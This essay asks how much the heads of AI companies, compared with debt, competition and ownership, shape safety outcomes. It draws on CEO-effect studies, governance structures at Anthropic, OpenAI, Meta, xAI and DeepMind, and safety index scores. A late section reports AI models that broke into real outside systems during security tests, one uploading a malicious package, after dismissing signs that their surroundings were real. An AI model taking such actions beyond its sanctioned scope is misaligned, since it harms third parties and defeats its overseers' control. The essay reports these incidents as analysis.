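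About one executive in ten has the disaster background, so the standard deviation of this yes-or-no trait is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. One standard deviation therefore goes with 0.3 × 24%, or about 7%, fewer injuries. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data on American workplaces, the standard deviation of the injury rate is about 1.3 times the average rate, so the trait is associated with (0.07 ÷ 1.3)², or about 0.3%, of the variance in injury rates.

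The 0.3% is only part of the CEO effect on injuries, because a childhood disaster is one of thousands of things that distinguish one executive from another. All of them together might account for 1% of the differences in injuries or for 20%.

### Debt, forecasts and owners

Cohn and Wardlaw studied how companies' finances relate to workplace injuries, using government injury records for 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to cause a missed day of work were 6.5% higher. The researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between workplaces can't explain the result. They note that the effect is larger than published estimates for safety inspections that end in a fine.

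Debt might still be a symptom of bad management, which could cause injuries as well. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three occasions when money arrived or disappeared for outside reasons:

- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a very low tax rate.
- In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies with loans about to fall due struggled to replace them.
- Changes in the oil price altered the cash available to other businesses that oil companies owned.

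In the three tests, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow went with 8.7%, 11.9% and 8.4% fewer injuries. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test, for example, covers 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. But a hidden difference in managers' skill could explain all three results only if it coincided with three unrelated events.

When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders also gain power over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces become more dangerous as these lenders push to cut costs.

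Stock markets can have a similar effect. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) compared companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Roughly one employee in 24 was injured in the first group, against one in 27 in the others. Employees in the first group also had heavier workloads, and their companies had cut discretionary spending. The pressure came from outside, but each chief executive decided how to respond to it. Some of the companies that missed their forecasts may have had chief executives who refused to raise workloads or cut spending to meet them.

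Private equity buyouts take a company off the stock market but usually load it with debt, so their effect on safety would be hard to predict if debt and the stock market were equally harmful. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates fell by roughly 11% to 15% after buyouts of listed American companies, and stayed down. They think relief from short-term pressure is part of the reason. New owners often bring in a new chief executive too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a company's structure. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list on the stock market, although Anthropic's founders will keep enough votes to resist some of the pressure.

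More money doesn't always make a company safer. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when metal prices went up, because every hour spent on safety then cost more in lost production. Extra cash on its own reduced injuries. AI companies in 2026 are more like mines in a boom than companies short of cash, so the temptation to hurry probably threatens safety more than a lack of funds does.

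### Hospitals

Hospitals offer a test because they are alike and their performance is a matter of life and death. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (2019), the economists Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun followed the chief executives of English public hospitals as they moved between hospitals. They found lasting differences in the chief executives' pay, which suggests that hospital boards thought some were worth more. But they found little evidence that individual chief executives changed hospital performance, on measures from finances to quality of care.

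This is the most direct evidence against the idea that chief executives matter for safety, but it may not apply to AI companies. English hospital chiefs tend to leave after a few years and work under national targets and budgets they didn't choose, whereas the founder of an AI company has chosen its purpose and hired its senior staff over a decade. The result also comes from the strict method that gave only 6.8% for social responsibility.

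### Can anyone compare the person with the pressure?

The results on injuries become roughly comparable if they are all put on the scale of one standard deviation, using the formula above.

| Factor | Change in injuries for one standard deviation | Share of differences between workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive grew up amid a severe disaster | about 7% fewer | 0.3% |
| More company debt | 5.6% more | 0.2% |
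| Less cash flow | 8.4% to 11.9% more | 0.4% to 0.8% |

This comparison is rough because the studies used different samples, but it suggests that one personal trait and one financial pressure have effects of about the same size, and that either could sound decisive or trivial depending on which column a newspaper printed.

All the shares are small partly because injuries are so irregular. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample had about four injuries a year for every 100 employees, and half of the workplaces had fewer than 100 employees. If injuries occur independently, the count at a site with 100 workers would typically vary by about two in either direction from year to year by chance. Injury rates also differed more between plants of the same company, which share a chief executive, than between companies. Chance and these differences between plants make it unlikely that the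 CEO effect on injuries at a given workplace is close to the 30% that Wernicke's group found for ratings. AI incidents are rarer than workplace injuries, so their counts are even more irregular.

The ideal study would take injury records for companies that had several chief executives over time, and estimate how much of the variation came from the executive, the company, the industry, and pressures such as debt and earnings forecasts. None of the studies above does this. Wernicke's group divided up the variation in ratings, and the injury studies tested particular traits or pressures. The injury data are also not well suited to such a study, because government surveys sampled most workplaces in Cohn and Wardlaw's records only once in eight years.

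Several studies examine a personal trait and outside pressure together and find that the two interact. A chief executive's childhood experience of a disaster had the strongest effect where the chief executive was powerful compared with the board, the company was under pressure to meet earnings targets, and unions were weak. Generalist chief executives made the most difference at companies that were short of money or faced fierce competition.

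Interaction between causes makes it harder to say whose fault an injury is. Suppose a careful chief executive's company has 4 injuries for every 100 workers, with or without pressure from competitors, while a careless one's has 4 without pressure and 6 with it. Either a careful executive or the absence of pressure would have prevented the two extra injuries, so both injuries can be attributed to either cause. A variance decomposition of the four cases attributes a third of the variation in injury rates to the executive, a third to the pressure and a third to their interaction.

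If the same holds for AI companies, fierce competition is a reason to pay more attention to who is in charge. Chief executives who blame the race for their decisions tend to assume that competition makes it matter less who is in charge.

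## How much power do the heads of AI companies hold?

In the study of chief executives who had lived through childhood disasters, the disaster mattered most when the executive was powerful compared with the board. If leaders make more difference when they have more freedom, the heads of AI companies should make a large difference, because they run young companies in a lightly regulated industry and some hold enough votes to keep their jobs against the wishes of every other shareholder.

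### Room to act

Management scholars used to disagree about whether top managers choose an organisation's course or habit and outside pressure fix it. In *Managerial Discretion* (1987), Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed that the two sides were describing different companies. On their account, an executive has discretion when the powerful people around a company would accept many different decisions and nobody can be sure in advance which one is best. The head of a film studio has plenty of discretion, while the head of a regulated water company has little.

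Fast growth, novel products and loose laws give chief executives more discretion, so the heads of AI companies seem to have a lot of it. But AI companies also have heavy fixed costs and powerful suppliers, which reduce it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's long-term spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, which is 60% of the $117 billion Anthropic expected to keep from its November share sale. Amodei could delay training a model by six weeks, but if he wanted to stop for two years, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing.

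An executive who is free to do something unusual won't necessarily do it. Hambrick and Finkelstein write that "discretion allows change and variations but does not ensure it".

Crossland and Hambrick tested the idea again in 2011, in 15 countries. They asked experts how much freedom chief executives had in each country. The CEO effect tended to be larger where the experts thought chief executives had more freedom. The United States came first and Sweden sixth. The estimates for single countries are uncertain, though. For Sweden, they found a CEO effect of 9.9% on return on assets, using 25 very large companies. In *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2021) used 178 listed Swedish companies and got 16.6%.

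Quigley and his colleagues were mainly interested in companies that aren't on the stock market, which earlier studies had ignored because they rarely publish reliable accounts. Swedish companies have to report their accounts to the government. The researchers compared the listed companies with 1,501 private ones, all with at least 250 employees, between 1997 and 2013. They then paired 174 private companies with 174 listed ones of similar size and profitability in the same industry.

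| Measure of results | CEO effect, private | CEO effect, listed |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 23.8% | 16.6% |
| Return on assets, matched pairs | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Return on equity | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Earnings before interest and tax | 18.9% | 10.9% |

The standard deviation of chief executives' effect on return on assets was about 6.7 percentage points at private companies and 5.0 at listed ones. So the gap isn't a side effect of private companies' results varying less for other reasons.

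This result fits the theory of discretion, but Quigley and colleagues had listed reasons to expect either this result or its opposite before they looked at the data. Chief executives of private companies have more freedom because they don't face stock analysts or quarterly targets. But a few owners who hold most of the shares can step in quickly, and private companies find it harder to raise money. The researchers warn against concluding that private ownership itself causes the difference. Lasting luck could also contribute, if private companies are more likely to depend for years on one customer or product.

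Anthropic has moved from the private group to the listed one, so based on these figures we would expect Amodei to have lost some freedom in November 2026. The founders' special share probably protects him from much of that loss.

### When a ruler dies

A leader's effect is easier to isolate in countries than in companies, because some national leaders die in office at times unrelated to how their country is doing. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, identifies 57 such leaders since the Second World War who died of natural causes or in accidents, and compares economic growth in the five years before and after each death. If leaders made no difference, growth should have shifted no more around these deaths than around any other date.

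Jones and Olken estimated that a national leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to economic growth each year, which would make the economy about 16% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be. They found this effect in autocracies, where few institutions could restrain the leader, but could not detect one in democracies.

*Hit or Miss?* (2009) compares assassination attempts that killed the leader with those that failed. Hitler left a Munich beer hall in November 1939 about 13 minutes before a bomb exploded beside where he had been speaking, and it's hard to think of a structural reason for that timing. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt failed.

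Other economists think that much of what looks like a leader effect on growth is noise. William Easterly argued in *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011) that growth varies far more within a leader's time in office than between leaders, especially in autocracies. Autocracies also tend to be poorer, with more erratic economies and worse statistics, so average growth would differ widely between their leaders even if none of them had any effect. Easterly and Steven Pennings later estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth, and found that average growth under a leader is a poor measure of their contribution.

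Their criticism applies most strongly to claims that a particular ruler caused a particular boom. It is weaker against Jones and Olken's general finding, because that study compared growth around rulers' deaths with the country's ordinary ups and downs. But 57 deaths is a small sample once split between autocrats and democrats, so I would put more weight on the direction of the result than on the 1.5-point estimate.

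A founder with most of an AI company's votes resembles an autocrat in that nobody inside the company can vote them out. But unhappy employees can leave much more easily than citizens can leave a dictatorship, and can take their knowledge to a rival.

### Who can overrule Amodei?

Anthropic has seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of them (four, by Zinner's count). According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and vote through a special class of stock, Class T. The founders' 50.1% share, known as Class F and held through their joint company, is enough to decide the other three directors.

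The directors can dismiss the chief executive, so the Trust could in principle remove Amodei by choosing directors willing to do it. But the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The Trust did not always have a working majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats was empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei and the other two shareholder-elected directors could therefore have outvoted the Trust's three on an ordinary question, though he presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own removal.

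Amodei doesn't control the founders' share alone either. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the founders own roughly equal stakes, and Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, reports that any four of the seven can decide how the share votes. If the other six each voted yes or no at random, Amodei's vote would decide the outcome only when they split three to three, in 20 cases out of 64, or 31%. If he and his sister Daniela always voted together, the pair would decide it in 20 cases out of 32, or 63%. Founders don't vote at random, and seven people who have worked together for years may rarely disagree, but Amodei's one-seventh of a controlling share still leaves him far from control.

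When most founders can't agree, the share follows the public shareholders' vote, Lichtenberg explains. It lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to Dina's (2026) *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, founders may also name successors in a confidential, ranked list, so part of the control over Anthropic could pass to people the public has never heard of.

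Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that, after the listing, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In June, Fortune (2026) called such a power a "kill switch".

This probably works through two votes. The founders' 50.1% is enough to win a general shareholder vote, and employees vote separately through Class E, a new kind of stock that the co-founders don't receive and that counts only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that the company planned to use employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If changing the Trust is one of those issues, Amodei would need at least three other founders and the workforce's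 support. That is a real obstacle for one person, but a much smaller one for a popular chief executive whose co-founders agree with him.

Big investors in Anthropic have less say than their stakes suggest. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. They do have influence as suppliers, because their contracts set when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it doesn't pay.

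### Altman, Zuckerberg, Musk and Hassabis

At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every one of its directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has no special share to protect him. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general that also lets the Foundation's safety committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

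Altman has a good deal of power in ordinary circumstances. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The safety committee can stop him, but only by overruling a decision already made. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Altman was one of them when the new structure took effect. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, which gives him more distance from the business.

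The arrangement could also change. One observer told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its terms made a stock market listing difficult, and that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

Zuckerberg's position is much simpler. Meta has ordinary shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten, and he owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which make up about 13.6% of the company. His share of the votes is therefore about

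(10 × 13.6) ÷ (10 × 13.6 + 86.4) = 61%.

Mark Zuckerberg can elect the whole board that supervises him at Meta. Other shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, and his votes have defeated them each time.

Musk has similar control over xAI. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, when he held roughly four-fifths of SpaceX's votes. In 2025, CNBC had reported that about a year after Musk founded xAI, the company dropped its legal status as a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic also has. Few people outside xAI had noticed before the report.

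Hassabis has the least formal power of the five, since his boss, Sundar Pichai, can replace him. Pichai answers to a board that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can elect because they hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Hassabis and his colleagues spent years negotiating for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later Pichai merged DeepMind with Google's other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of both, which gave him more people and computers to direct, though Pichai could take them away.

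| Chief executive | Who can remove them? | Votes of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The board, most of it chosen by the Trust | One of seven in the founders' company |
| Altman | The board, all of it chosen by the Foundation | No controlling stake |
| Zuckerberg | The board, which he can elect | About 61% |
| Musk | In practice nobody, through SpaceX | A large majority |
| Hassabis | Pichai and Alphabet's board | No controlling stake |

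Based on formal control alone, the replacement test would give Zuckerberg and Musk the largest personal share in what their companies do, and Hassabis the smallest. However, the table does not rank influence over safety. Hassabis may persuade Pichai of nearly everything he wants, and Altman once got his job back after a dismissal that was within the rules.

### Five days in November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

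On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news only shortly before everyone else.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the board appointed a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Murati and Sutskever both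 signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would come back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Altman didn't get his board seat back until March 2024, when a law firm completed a review. According to Stokel-Walker, the firm concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about AI safety.

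Two of the directors who dismissed Altman have since given their accounts. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and accused Altman of giving them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had wanted to remove Altman for at least a year. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another. Much of the memo's evidence came from Murati. He also said that, in the days after the dismissal, the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put its leaders in charge of OpenAI. Toner has disputed his description of her role in those discussions.

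Sutskever also testified that he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. This was a serious misjudgment, because the staff turned out to be the people the board needed most.

One reading of the episode is that Altman was unusually powerful. He had no controlling shares and had lost his job under the company's own rules, yet he was back within five days and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. The employees asked for Altman and Brockman by name, even after the board had offered them two other chief executives.

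On the structural reading, Altman won because other people's interests happened to match his. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Microsoft supplied the computers and had rights to much of the technology, so it could offer jobs to the whole staff. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Any chief executive whose removal threatened the same sale might have had the same support if the same partner had been ready to hire everyone.

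The facts don't clearly favor one of these readings. The staff's rejection of Murati and Shear may have come from loyalty to Altman, but Murati herself wanted him back, and investors were pressing for his return too. Neither interim chief had the chance to offer the staff a secure share sale without him. The board also gave the staff almost no explanation. If it had published Sutskever's evidence on the Friday it fired Altman, or won Microsoft's support first, the dismissal might have lasted.

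Of the individual choices in the affair, Sutskever's mattered most clearly. Dismissing Altman took four of the board's six votes, and Sutskever supplied the fourth. When he changed sides on Monday, the board lost its only member with any standing among the researchers. A different chief scientist might never have voted to remove Altman, so an account based only on the contest between Altman and Microsoft is incomplete.

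For AI safety, a chief executive's power to keep the job is also a separate matter from what they do in it. The events of November 2023 are good evidence that Altman was very hard to remove, whether because of his own abilities or the interests of those around him. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have trained or released its models differently under Murati or Shear, since neither held the post long enough to make such decisions.

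## Can the record of AI companies separate the person from the company?

Studies of the CEO effect can separate the person from the company only if the company has changed chief executives, so they would have to leave out OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The closest any leading AI company has come to such a change is Altman's five days out of office at OpenAI.

### Six companies, four report cards

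The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has asked panels of AI researchers and governance specialists four times to grade companies on safety. The *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covers six companies, the *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 seven, the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 eight and the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of July 2026 nine. Reviewers give letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute converts these to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averages them.

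| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.53 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 1.85 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | |
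| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 | |

The first six companies have 24 scores between them, averaging 1.55, and the squared distances from that average add up to 10.7. Lasting differences between companies account for 9.0 of this (84%). General rises or falls in scores between editions account for 0.8 (7%), and companies moving up or down on their own account for the remaining 0.9 (8%). If the scores were random, differences between companies would still account for about 22% by chance, and correcting for that lowers the 84% to about 80%.

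The scores can't be used to separate a chief executive's contribution to a company's lead from that of the company itself. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg each led the same company through all four editions, so the companies' share, which is still 83% if Zhipu is left out, could reflect either or both.

Anthropic's average is 0.98 above the overall average. Amodei could account for all of that difference, or the rest of the company could account for 1.50 while he lowers the score by 0.52. Every split that adds up to 0.98 fits the scores equally well. Twenty more editions wouldn't separate his effect from the company's if he were still in charge for all of them.

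The lasting influence of the chief executive and the company together is therefore at most 84%. Chief executives would account for all of it only if no other difference between the companies mattered, including who owns them, what they sell and which country they work in.

In Quigley and Graffin's study of companies that do change leaders, chief executives accounted for about 41% of the variation in profits that they and their companies together explained. If the same ratio held for AI companies, chief executives would account for about 35% of the differences in safety scores. This is closer to a guess than an estimate, because most executives in that study took over a company that somebody else had built.

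The scores are also imperfect measures of safety. Reviewers see mostly what companies choose to publish, so they can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. The *FLI AI Safety Index* used 34 indicators in summer 2025 and 37 a year later, and the panel changed too. Reviewers know which company they are grading, so their opinion of its chief executive may affect the grade. Some of them certainly considered what leaders say, because in 2026 they complained that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" the risks of frontier AI.

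xAI's score fell from 1.17 in December 2025, before SpaceX bought it, to 0.65 in July 2026. Musk ran the company before and after the sale, so his character alone can't explain the fall. The change of owner may not explain it either. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more over the same months, xAI failed for the first time to return the institute's questionnaire, and the reviewers had two new indicators, covering military use and major incidents.

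As with profits, the calculation leaves out whatever the companies have in common. Anthropic scored highest in July 2026, 0.65 points ahead of Google DeepMind but 1.34 points short of an A. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems much more capable than today's. Reviewers mostly attribute the shared shortfall to structural causes. In 2024 they said companies could not resist the profit motive without independent oversight. In 2026 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that the race for capabilities had become more extreme and that companies had backed away from earlier commitments.

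### The same leader, a different policy

If a company changes its policy while its chief executive stays, a fixed trait of that person can't fully explain the change. The leading AI companies have changed policy under the same chief executive often enough to give some evidence.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both men resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised computing power. Sam Altman was chief executive when OpenAI made the promise and when it dissolved the team.

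In those ten months, customer demand for ChatGPT had increased the need for computing power, and Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed sides, which left the team with a much weaker sponsor. Any chief executive might have moved the computers to the product that paid for them. Altman may also have made a promise when it was easy to keep and dropped it when it became hard, which would be a consistent trait rather than a change. OpenAI's internal records of who asked for computers and who refused the requests could help settle this.

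Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards the company needed before it trained or released more dangerous models. Many readers took this as a promise to stop, alone if necessary, when the safeguards weren't ready. The third version, published early in 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do, and drops the promise to stop alone.

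Amodei says the new version gives the company flexibility it needs, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But an Anthropic employee had also pushed for the change and publicly took a significant share of the responsibility for it. Earlier versions had also let the company revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. After giving up the promise, Anthropic still delayed training on its own in November.

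Google published principles for AI in 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025, with Sundar Pichai still chief executive, Google removed those pledges. In a blog post about the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

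Different companies changed their policies in the same direction. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. The same four had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, some by making the promise depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

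Four chief executives with very different reputations loosened the same two kinds of promise within about two years. Separate personal motives are unlikely to explain this. Competition, a friendlier attitude to defence work in Washington and the lack of any penalty for backing out are more plausible causes. This counts against press portraits that explain each company by casting its chief executive as a fixed type, such as a survivalist or a seller.

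The record doesn't show that the individuals were irrelevant. Amodei may have sincerely changed his mind and concluded that a pause by one company does more harm than good. A more stubborn person in the same job might also have kept the promise and accepted the consequences. Finding out requires comparing companies that faced the same pressure at the same time.

### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use the companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without a person in control. It lost the contract, and the Pentagon labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant mainly for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

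xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said it respected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although it also allowed all lawful uses. How far OpenAI's terms really differed from those Anthropic had asked for depends on how the contract's wording works in practice, which outsiders can't judge.

This is some of the best evidence that competition doesn't dictate everything an AI company does. A Fortune newsletter republished as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August, so the $200 million contract was a small sacrifice, about 0.3% of one year's sales. The supply-chain label was a greater threat, because it could have driven away other customers that work for the military.

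It is much weaker evidence about Amodei personally. His co-founders share most of his views on AI's dangers, and many employees joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Some of them might have left if the company had given in, while OpenAI had less of that reputation to lose. Another co-founder in his job would probably have refused too. An executive hired from a defence contractor would probably have signed, but the board was never likely to hire someone like that.

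The two companies weren't in quite the same position either. By the time OpenAI signed, Altman had seen what happened to a company that refused. Anthropic's departure had also left a customer looking for a supplier. In a cleaner test, both companies would have answered on the same day without knowing the other's decision.

Amodei's control over the contract didn't give him much control over what the military did with the model. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes reports connecting Claude to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the system had been used, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. If the reports are right, Anthropic's restrictions allowed its model to play a part in one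 of the worst outcomes anyone has connected with it.

### Different leaders, the same failure

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems.

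Anthropic came first in the July 2026 index, Google DeepMind third and Meta fourth. If careless chief executives had caused these failures, one would expect them at Meta and not at Anthropic. They more likely came from something the three companies share. All three had built agents able to break into real systems and were asking them to practise, but their methods for isolating the tests hadn't kept up.

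Three reports aren't enough to show how often intrusions happen, though. Suppose one company had 4 intrusions in 10,000 tests and another had 1 in 500. The first would get four times as many headlines even though its failure rate was one-fifth as high. None of the coverage gives the number of tests, so nobody outside the companies can work out the rates, which could hide a large difference between the chief executives.

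The shared cause could also be a decision that all three leaders made, such as pushing staff to test quickly. In that case each leader's contribution under the replacement test would be near zero, even though all three could be at fault.

A leader has more control over how a company responds to an intrusion than over whether one happens. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than evidence that its models had bad goals. It later reversed this position in its September assessment, judging the behaviour misaligned because the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. After the Hugging Face hack in the summer, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added security controls. These responses are hard to compare because the damage differed, as did the number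 of people who already knew about it.

### Similar promises after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set out what level of risk was too great to accept, how it would keep its models below that level, and what it would do if it couldn't. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind had done so a few days before the summit. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month.

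Musk and Zuckerberg disagree with Amodei about a great deal, yet all three of their companies produced the same kind of safety framework. A promise made in front of governments seems to be part of the reason, and laws later added pressure. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached.

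The similarity between the documents doesn't rule out the influence of individuals, because companies may have copied each other, as Amodei's "race to the top" predicts. Anthropic published first, OpenAI followed three months later, and the rest came after. If rivals copied Anthropic, the similarity reflects its founders' influence on the whole industry, which a comparison between companies would miss. But an outside group of evaluators, now called METR, was promoting the same idea in 2023, so the companies may have had a common source.

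The documents also differ considerably in quality. In July 2026 the reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. Mistral and Zhipu had signed up in Seoul, but according to the institute, neither had published a full framework two years later. So a public promise made some difference, but the results varied among the companies that made it.

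Even the better frameworks leave a lot of discretion to whoever is in charge. The reviewers want OpenAI to prevent its leadership from overriding the internal group that assesses a model's risks. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Two companies with almost identical frameworks could make very different decisions if their chief executives disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

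### People who have seen more than one company

In profit studies, some of the best evidence comes from people who ran two companies. A similar comparison is possible for AI companies, because staff often move between them.

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on the first and largest stage of training language models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards AI that can improve itself, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

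Coxon worked under both Altman and Amodei, whom public accounts treat as near opposites. He found the same fault in both companies, which is evidence of a shared cause, and he identified that cause as the race. Hubinger's agreement adds weight because he still works at Anthropic and had reasons to keep quiet. But one company can be well ahead of the other even if both fall short of Coxon's standard. Coxon also worked on making models more capable, so he may have seen less of the safety work.

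David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. Digital Market Reports, in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026), quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Blaming the culture doesn't tell us much about who is responsible. Altman has had years to shape it, but it could also have gone wrong because the company grew so quickly. And the press reports on people who resign in protest, not on those who stay, so we can't tell from a few departures what most employees think.

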